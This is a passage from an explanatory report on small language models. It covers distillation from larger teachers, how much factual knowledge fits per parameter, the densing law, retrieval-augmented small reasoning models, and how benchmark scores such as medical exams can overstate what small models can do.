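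The last bracket has the same form as the size and data penalties in the 2022 scaling law, so a larger student or more tokens brings the student closer to its teacher. The rest of the formula produces what researchers call the capacity gap. A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the second, because its predictions are harder for the student to reproduce. At first L_T falls by more than the second term rises, but past some point the second term rises faster, and a better teacher makes a worse student. That point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student could reach alone, so a well-trained student can benefit from a better teacher than a poorly trained student of the same size can.

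Under a literal reading of the formula, a student can never outperform its teacher, because the second term is always positive. Some students in the experiments did outperform their teachers, so the formula does not describe every case.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the student's training compute is below a threshold, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. Anyone who wants just one small model would do better to use the teacher's training compute on the student. Even running an existing teacher can take a lot of compute. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, a teacher ten times the student's size uses 20 operations for every 6 used to train the student, which more than quadruples the total. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute for both training and running the teacher,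 the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always caught up with training with a teacher. So on general text, a teacher helps a small model reach its limit sooner but does not raise the limit. Like the 2022 law, this law predicts loss on web text and does not directly predict scores on mathematics or other narrow tasks.

The capacity gap does seem to carry over to reasoning, though. Jin and colleagues' largest teacher, with about 120 billion parameters, produced their worst student. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a stronger one's long reasoning. This may be because compatibility between teacher and student matters more than the teacher's strength. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), two 4-billion-parameter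 teachers with broadly similar scores taught the same 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the one whose reasoning was more like the student's consistently gave better results. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that students improve quickly with teachers that are easy to imitate, but plateau early. The best teacher in its experiments was ahead of the student but close enough for the student to learn from.

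For very small models, the best teacher may be no larger than the student. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranked teachers by how well their training signal suited the student. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, a copy of itself that could see a correct solution ranked well above any larger model. A student with 1.7 billion parameters got more from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on at least one of the tasks.

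### Does the student copy style or ability?

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

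But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, compared with 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged 98% of its answers to have an authoritative tone, up from 57%. The raters had trouble telling a confident wrong answer from a right one.

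Narrow imitation worked much better. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training and ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on varied conversations lowered the model's score to 15%, while training on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of this kind of question raised it to 27%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, and that open models needed better base training rather than more imitation. They tried only simple training on written answers and noted that better ways of collecting data might change the result.

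The same simple method worked much better for the DeepSeek-R1 students. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1, without reinforcement learning. The table gives percentage scores for some of the Qwen students. MATH-500 is a selection of problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
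|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

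The students clearly learned more than R1's style, since the smallest scored 29% on AIME, which a model can't do just by sounding confident. How close they came to R1 depended on their size and on the test. The smallest reached 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 36% of its score on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. It beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did worse on science questions and code.

The 2023 objection still seems to apply to weak students. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same 20,480 mathematics solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student improved from 14.7% to 66.0% on AIME. Although it had trained only on mathematics, it also rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA. The 1.7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing on any test,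 including mathematics, and its answers stayed long. It seems to have copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning to reason.

Ren and colleagues also found that the teacher's way of working transfers best. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model on solutions to a simple arithmetic game, in which the teacher tried combinations, checked them and backed up when they failed. This raised the model's AIME score to 41.7%, while training on real mathematics solutions with the trial and error removed raised it only to 17.0%. That may explain a finding by Lippmann and Yang (2025), as reported in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), that answers written in one consistent style can improve a student more than a stronger model's complex reasoning. Style and ability may be inseparable in reasoning tasks, because the habit of checking a step is partly a style of writing.

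Even with on-policy distillation, smaller students fall further short of their teacher. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into three smaller ones and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. When the models answered without long reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 92% of the teacher's score, the 1.7-billion-parameter student 74% and the 0.6-billion-parameter student 55%. With long reasoning, the figures were 76%, 46% and 34%.

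Much of the loss in long reasoning came from students that failed to stop. The teacher gave stopping a high probability where a student had already stopped, but in a typical attempt that ran to the length limit, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Training could therefore keep or remove a student's existing stops but not add new ones, and it kept those that followed a right answer. At the start, about half of the largest student's stops followed a right answer, compared with 4% of the smallest's, so the smallest was left with almost none and often kept writing after it reached the right number.

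On a narrow task, a small student model can equal its larger teacher. In *Machine Learning Without Data*, Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues start with a task description and 10 to 50 examples, have a teacher generate about 10,000 more, filter them with simple rules and fine-tune a small model on those that pass. A 3-billion-parameter student equalled or beat its 70-billion-parameter teacher on nine of ten datasets, for tasks including sorting general questions into categories, removing personal details from text and issuing commands to software. On the tenth, sorting bank customers' questions, it was 1.5 points behind, which is within the variation between runs. A 4-billion-parameter student equalled or beat a 120-billion-parameter teacher on seven of eight datasets.

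Golebiowski and colleagues work for Distil Labs, a company that sells this service, and their comparison favours the student because the teacher got a fixed prompt and a few examples, while the student trained on thousands. On one dataset, ordering pizza through software commands, the teacher scored 50% and the student 70%. A 70-billion-parameter model probably could have done better with the same training. Still, the comparison is relevant to a business choosing between prompting a large model and training a small one, and on these tasks the small one is as good and much cheaper.

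### Do small models depend on large ones?

If small models get their best abilities from larger ones, they can't replace the frontier, because someone has to train the large model first. Even if everyone used small models, a few organisations would still need to build large ones, or progress would slow. *DeepSeek-R1* supports this view. Its 32-billion-parameter student scored 26 points higher on AIME than a model of the same size trained only with reinforcement learning, and the report concludes that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

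Evidence is mixed on whether a small model can improve through reinforcement learning alone, with a program to check its answers and no teacher. In DeepSeek's early attempts, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made no meaningful progress on AIME, and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But after such training, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

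It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning adds anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K questions it could solve, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

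Reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training, the model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the original model could solve each of them within 64 attempts.

Some later experiments did produce new abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that this happens when the original training covered the task only thinly and the practice problems are just beyond what the model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) chose problems this way, and its models learned to solve some problems they had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Smaller models may benefit less. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*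 (2025), models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their untrained versions as the number of attempts grew to 16, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lead shrank.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve problems that had been out of reach. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the range of problems the distilled student could solve at all barely changed in most cases. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and test, it solved fewer problems in one attempt than it could solve in 32 or 48 attempts before training. The results seem to conflict, probably because the distillation methods differ. A teacher's written solution can contain steps the student would never have produced, while on-policy distillation only grades what the student writes. Like reinforcement learning, it can therefore teach little if the student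 never tries the right approach. A small model that needs a new approach has to get it from another source, so far usually a larger model's solutions.

Another reply is that teachers no longer have to be larger than their students. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), several frontier developers now train separate copies of one model in mathematics, code and other subjects by reinforcement learning, then distil all the copies into a single model of the same size. Nvidia used more than ten such teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These are large models, and their developers use the method to combine skills, so it is weak evidence about whether small models can do without larger ones. *Dr. OPD* (2026) reports a similar result at small scale, where a 4-billion-parameter student outperformed a copy of itself that had already been through reinforcement learning. But the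 copy still depends on what reinforcement learning can teach a model of that size.

Students can also outperform larger teachers, as Limite 1B did. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how this happens. The student was Gemma-4-E4B, a Google model with an effective size of about 4 billion parameters, and the teacher had 31 billion. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the student started at 16.5% and the teacher scored 68.9%. During on-policy distillation, the student rose to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% as training continued.

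A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions, and the teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it succeeds on 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of tasks. Before distillation, the student gets one decision right 99% of the time and the other only 10%, so it succeeds on 9.9%. Distillation pulls both rates towards 83%. If the weak decision improves much faster than the strong one deteriorates, the student is good at both for a while, and its success rate peaks at 82%. With more training, it loses its advantage on the first decision and ends up level with the teacher.

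Zhong and colleagues prevented the decline by ignoring the teacher wherever it rated a choice lower than the student did but the student had succeeded with that choice. Students trained this way scored up to 20 points higher than their teachers. *Dr. OPD* also uses the student's success or failure to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow. Its 1.7-billion-parameter student beat a 4-billion-parameter teacher on average in mathematics.

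So a student can outscore its teacher. But both methods need a way to check whether an attempt succeeded, which limits them to the kinds of task where small models already do well. Only the students were trained further, so neither result shows that a small model would stay ahead of a large one trained on the same tasks.

Most of the strongest small models did get their abilities from larger ones, as the dependence argument says, but that doesn't mean they need the newest large models. The capacity gap suggests that a moderately better teacher is often the best choice, and anyone can already download several. If frontier developers stopped sharing their models, small models could keep improving for some time at tasks with checkable answers, but they would have more trouble learning any new abilities that the next large models had.

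## What can a small model not hold, and can looking things up replace it?

A small model can learn how to reason from a teacher model's solutions, but it still needs facts to reason about. phi-4 beat its teacher at contest mathematics but answered only 3% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly. That fits the hypothesis that skills need far fewer parameters than arbitrary facts do.

Long multiplication is a skill with a few rules that cover every pair of numbers, so a model that has learned them doesn't need to store any products. But no rule gives the year a particular museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a rough minimum for the storage such a fact needs. Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the museum could have opened in any of about 500 years, storing the right one takes log₂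 500 ≈ 9 bits. General knowledge can narrow the range, but reasoning can't reduce the number of bits to zero.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how many facts a model can store separately from how well it uses them. Their models reuse the same layers, as HRM-Text does. In controlled tests, storage stayed at about 2 bits per parameter when layers were reused, but the models became much better at questions that require combining several facts. Their full models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests.

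### How many facts fit in a billion parameters?

Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented facts, because it can't deduce them and the researchers know exactly how much information the facts contain. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that well-trained models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory.

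Suppose each invented person has a birth date drawn from 67,200 possible days, a birthplace from 200 cities, a university from 300, a subject from 100, an employer from 263, and one of two genders. Each biography then contains

log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, or at most about 42 million biographies. Storing that many would leave no room for grammar, arithmetic or anything else.

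The figure of 2 bits per parameter is only a rule of thumb, because the result depends on the experimental set-up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits using random data, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 when the models had to memorise random labels. By those figures, the same billion parameters would hold between 17 million and 76 million biographies.

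In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because the training was too short and poorly tuned. They trained tiny models on random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and looked for the smallest width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) at which a model could memorise a whole set. The necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough, and the model's single layer had 4,617 parameters, apparently more than ten facts per parameter.

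But the 4,617 parameters don't include the table that holds each token's list of numbers. Every subject and object in the experiment had its own token, so the table had 16,643 rows of about 19 numbers, or some 316,000 parameters. Each fact picks one of 16,640 possible objects, which takes 14 bits, so the whole model stored about 700,000 bits in 321,000 parameters. That is 2.2 bits per parameter, and Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six of their largest sets. Their results support the older figure more than they undermine it, though they don't settle what happens in a large model, where the table doesn't grow with the number of facts. They also found that facts with some structure need less room, so there is no sharp line between skills and facts. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the reverse is also true, and the models made use of this.

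*Physics of Language Models* estimates that, at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters but scores only 3% on SimpleQA, so limited capacity alone can't explain its low score.

Part of the explanation is that a fact has to appear many times in training for a model to store it. The models in *Physics of Language Models* stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Few obscure facts appear that often in ordinary training text. In a sample of 78 questions, Li found that views of a subject's Wikipedia page were a good predictor of whether models answered correctly. Even for prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%, probably because most texts that mention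 a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

A developer who curates the training data can repeat chosen facts as often as necessary, so a small model could probably learn one company's products or one branch of medicine thoroughly, though it couldn't learn every subject that well.

### What the densing law measures

On many tests, small models are improving quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly. They define a model's density as

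ρ = N̂/N

where N is its actual parameter count and N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

A model's effective size is the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would reach the same score. To estimate it, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve relating size to loss on the tests' answers. Most of these models were too weak to score above chance, so the researchers used existing open-weight models to fit a second curve relating loss to score. They then worked backwards from score to loss to size. For most models, this means extrapolating well beyond the sizes they trained.

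Among 29 open-weight models released since 2023, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which means the model size needed for a given score halved in the same time. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with about 35% of the parameters. A later version of the analysis, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 51 models and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

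The law describes the best model at each date, not a typical one. It covers five tests: MMLU, the MATH contest problems, two sets of short programming problems and a set of logic puzzles. Other tests would give other rates, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and the pace seems to vary. In the Nvidia position paper's example, models of at most 1.7 billion parameters match 70-billion-parameter models from two years before, which means the necessary size halves about every four and a half months. In Li's example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, which means it halves only every eleven months. At the law's rate of one halving every 3.5 months, the 2026 model would need fewer than 60 million parameters.

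Shrinking an existing model doesn't seem to be an easy way to keep up with the trend. Xiao and colleagues found that models shrunk by distillation or by pruning, which removes some of the parameters, usually had lower density than the originals.

### Do facts follow the same trend?

Li built Incompressible Knowledge Probes partly to find out. It has 1,400 short factual questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. The harder ones come mainly from Wikidata, a public database, and from computer scientists' publication records. For the questions based on publication records, the model has to name a researcher's field and something connected with their work. Six models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a question belongs in the third tier if Qwen3-32B can answer it but Qwen2.5-7B can't, and in the seventh if none of the six can.

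Li tested 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. For mixtures of experts, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count. A model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, should therefore hold more knowledge than an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning added only 2.3 points on average across 30 models and made no difference in the most obscure tier.

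Li then fitted this formula to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ t

Here t is the release date in months. If the size needed for a given score halved every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would gain β₁ log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. This rules out a halving time of 3.5 months, but it doesn't prove that progress on facts is zero. At the top of the interval, the size needed to know a given share of the facts would halve about every 14 months.

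Developers' published scores on other tests show a similar pattern. The table gives the monthly gain, in percentage points, for models of a fixed size. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that requires more reasoning.

| Test | Models | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 |
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

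Scores on the two tests of plain recall hardly changed. Scores on GPQA, which requires specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, improved fastest, so some questions that seem to test knowledge must depend a good deal on skill.

The first version of Li's study had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, flagged about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, where the name fitted more than one person. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Fixing both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version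 gives its estimates ranges of about threefold in either direction.

The flat trend over time held up much better, surviving every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, including adjusting for developer and model family and leaving out the open-weight models that define the tiers. Refusals could still distort it, because a model scores zero when it declines to answer, even if it could have answered correctly. If newer models decline more often, that could hide real progress. But the first version also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which favours declining over guessing, and its trend was flat too.

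The reason for the flat trend is less clear. Li argues that facts can't be compressed, and the capacity experiments support this. Developers may instead have had little reason to devote training to obscure facts. Either way, as Sturb and LawrenceC point out, the result doesn't refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues didn't intend the law to cover factual recall.

### Can retrieval fill the gap?

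A model that hasn't stored a fact may be able to look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system cuts documents into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. An agent can also write its own search queries, read the results and search again.

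Some researchers therefore propose a small reasoning core, a model that reasons well but knows little and gets its facts from documents or other models. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) built two such models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, in *OCC-RAG*. They trained Qwen3 base models on about 3.25 million synthetic questions, mixing passages that held the answer with others that only looked relevant. The models learned to analyse the question, quote evidence and state whether it was sufficient before answering. In about 43,000 cases the passages didn't contain the answer, and the right response was to decline.

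The OCC-RAG models matched or beat general models two to six times their size at answering questions from supplied text. On ConFiQA, which tests whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 9.5 points higher than Qwen3-1.7B.

The main limitation of these results is that Savkin and colleagues gave the models the passages, so the tests don't show how well a small model would search for them. They also took passages for some of their training questions from the training portion of MuSiQue, one of the tests they reported, which probably helped on that test. And they used larger models to create the training data, one with 120 billion parameters to write questions and one with 27 billion to write the reasoning.

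Small models may also make poorer use of what they find. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models of up to 14 billion parameters on contest mathematics and graduate-level science. They interrupted failed solutions and had the model continue several times from the same point. If no continuation reached the right answer, they took this as a sign that the model lacked some knowledge. They then added a prompt to reconsider (such as "Wait, is that correct?"), a relevant hint from a much larger model, or a hint meant for a different problem.

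The wrong hint had little effect, and the prompt to reconsider helped modestly. The relevant hint helped much more. Small models got stuck for lack of knowledge more often than larger ones, but they generally gained less from the relevant hint.

Repeated failure is an imperfect sign of missing knowledge, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each continuation would still fail all eight 43% of the time. The hints may also have supplied some of the reasoning, since a strong model wrote them for each problem. It is therefore less certain that the models lacked facts in particular, but they still differed in how well they used help.

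Training can reduce this disadvantage. Lee and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model to send short questions to larger models when it got stuck. The larger models couldn't see the original problem, and the system rejected questions that copied too much of it. The share of 1,158 hard problems that the small model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%. Qwen3-14B solved 42% on its own and cost 2.7 times as much to run. The trained model also did better than alternatives that retrieved documents.

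This is probably the best evidence so far for a small reasoning core, although the model solved only 17% of the problems with one attempt at each and still depends on larger models.

### Which tasks need stored knowledge anyway?

Retrieval is easiest when the question names its subject and some document states the answer, such as the year a particular bridge opened. There is little direct evidence on when it isn't enough. Lee and colleagues found that models got stuck, apparently because they lacked knowledge, much more often in science than in mathematics, but they didn't test whether a search engine would have helped.

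Research problems are probably hard for a model that knows little, because a problem statement rarely names the result that solves it. A mathematician has to suspect that a useful theorem exists before looking it up. Limite 1B's weakness on research-level questions may be an example of this. Similarly, when a patient's symptoms suggest several common illnesses and one rare one, a doctor who has never heard of the rare one may not think to search further.

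A model also needs some knowledge to judge its sources. Savkin and colleagues gave several models a passage stating that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, then asked who the first US president was. OCC-RAG-1.7B followed the passage, as it was trained to do, and answered "Charles de Gaulle", while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered "George Washington" from memory. Following the text suits a company that wants answers based only on its own documents, but on the open web it would make the model repeat any errors it retrieved.

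Some work uses too many facts to look up one at a time. Translating a novel or writing a large program in a specialised language takes thousands of small pieces of knowledge about idiom and usage. Each passage the model looks up gives it more text to read, which offsets some of the computation saved by its small size.

Finally, a model that decides when to search has to detect when it lacks a fact. When Li asked Google's smaller Gemma models questions from the three most obscure tiers, 89% to 97% of their unsuccessful responses were wrong answers rather than refusals. For GPT-5 mini and nano, OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3% to 4%. So developers can apparently train a small model to refuse questions it can't answer, even if it has no room for the missing facts.

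## Do small models hold up outside the tests they were built for?

Small models can match much larger ones at contest mathematics, sorting customers' questions and answering from a supplied text. In each case, someone picked the task in advance and trained the model for it. A hospital or a software company can't rely on such preparation, because its questions are new and awkwardly presented, and nobody has marked the part that matters.

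### How a test score can overstate ability

The simplest reason a model might do better on a test than outside it is contamination, which means that its training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for copies. They can instead test the model on questions that are newer than it is, such as the 2026 AIME for VibeThinker-1.5B. They can also show the model a fragment of a test question and ask for the rest, because a model that can reconstruct a detailed question from a short fragment has probably seen it before.

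A model can be tuned to a test without copying its questions. Practice in the test's format can raise a score a lot, and what the model learns may be real but narrow. Phi-1, for example, lost its lead on HumanEval when tested on unusual new problems. To detect tuning, researchers keep the subject and change the format, or switch to another test of the same skill. Small models are probably more prone to this problem, since many became good by concentrating on one kind of work. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks.

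A test can also make a task easier by giving the model information it would otherwise have to find. A medical question may list four possible diagnoses, and a coding question may show only the function that contains the fault, but doctors and programmers don't start with that information. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the whole task and measuring how far its score falls, counting false alarms as well as successes.

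Large models benefit from all of this too. It matters to the comparison only if it helps small models more.

### Medical exams with and without the answer choices

Hospitals often can't let patient records leave the building, which gives them a practical reason to want small models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Indian entrance exams, a set of harder clinical cases, and a test on whether research abstracts support given claims. The table gives each model's overall percentage score, calculated from its results on the four tests.

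| Provider | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS 20B | 77.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna (size undisclosed) | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash (284 billion) | 86.8 | V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) | 86.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 9B | 82.9 | Qwen 3.7 Plus (size undisclosed) | 88.3 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 83.9 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B | 73.3 | Mistral Large 3 (675 billion) | 83.7 |
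| Google | MedGemma 4B | 78.1 | MedGemma 27B | 84.7 |

The larger models led by 8.7 points on average, but that figure depends on which models count as small and large. DeepSeek V4 Flash was counted as small, though its 284 billion parameters are far too many for a consumer device. Without the DeepSeek pair, the average gap is 10.4 points. When Nananukul and Kejriwal replaced the two models of undisclosed size with open-weight models of known size, the average gap across all six pairs was 7.2 points.

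The "larger" model is also not always its maker's best. In programming tests published in August by Ruby on Rails (2026), a web-development project, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 73%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same maker, scored 84%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Luna are only one point apart in medicine, but on the programming tests DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65%, eight points behind Luna.

The smaller models' scores varied much more than the larger ones' did. On the licensing exam, the six larger models were within 5.9 points of each other, while the smaller ones spanned 26.5 points, from 67.5% to 94.0%. Qwen 3.5 9B beat Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size, by 24.4 points. Age explains some of that gap, because the Llama model is 20 months older. But Ministral 8B came out only three months before Qwen 3.5 9B and scored 14.5 points lower. A hospital that has to run its own model may therefore gain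 more by choosing well among small models than by finding a way to use a large one.

Longer answers may also have helped Qwen 3.5 9B, which used about three times as many tokens as Ministral 8B. At hosting companies' prices, Qwen cost $1.09 per thousand correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, scored only one point higher and was cheaper, at $0.88. Qwen can, however, run on the hospital's own hardware.

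Nananukul and Kejriwal then removed the answer choices from three of the tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the free-text answers. A human expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall probably doesn't reflect lost ability, because a question that asks for the best of four options may have several defensible answers without them. But the gap between smaller and larger models grew in all six pairs, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4, so the multiple-choice format had understated it.

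The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, lost the most when the answer choices were removed. With the choices, MedGemma 27B scored 86% on these three tests, slightly ahead of the general models Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which are 15 and 25 times its size. Without them, it scored about 49%, while the study's cost figures imply about 54% for Maverick and 57% for Mistral Large. We would expect this pattern if MedGemma had been tuned to the test format, but two models from one family can't prove that it was.

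Contamination is a less likely explanation for the gap. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to write the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 9%. Success doesn't prove that a model had memorised the question, because distinctive choices can reveal the subject. Still, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and this difference grew to 14.5 points when they had to answer without the choices.

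Memory probably doesn't explain the larger models' lead, even though they reconstructed more questions. On the questions that only the larger model of a pair got right, its reconstruction rate was 6.5 points below its own average, so the larger models did better on questions that were less familiar to them.

### How many months behind are they?

Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the best models performed at a small model's current level. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the models on two exams, a composite index, and LMArena, a site where people ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers.

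How far small models lag behind the frontier varies a good deal from one measure to another. On GPQA, Microsoft's phi-4, from December 2024, beat every frontier model in Epoch AI's data released in June 2024 or earlier. On LMArena, it was rated below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which was 18 months older. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better on LMArena than on GPQA. In March 2025 its LMArena rating was higher than that of GPT-4o from ten months earlier, but its GPQA score was about level with that of a GPT-4 version from 16 months earlier.

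In a newer estimate covering open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its capabilities index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But open models are often very large. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model when it came out, has 753 billion parameters according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Just holding them in memory at one byte each would take more than 20 gaming graphics cards.

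The same index includes at least one model that would fit on a single card with some compression. A hosted version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, scored 144.9 in February 2026. That is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and o3 (147.3, released in April 2025). By this measure, the small model was 10 to 12 months behind, near the top of the 2025 range. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true lag could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

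Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by almost half. On nine public benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 reached a given score roughly four to six months after closed models first did. On eight benchmarks whose makers keep the questions private, the delay was eight to ten months. This is probably because developers of open models train on material close to the public tests, deliberately or not. The difference could also arise because the private benchmarks cover different subjects, including more reasoning puzzles. Also, to protect their questions, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

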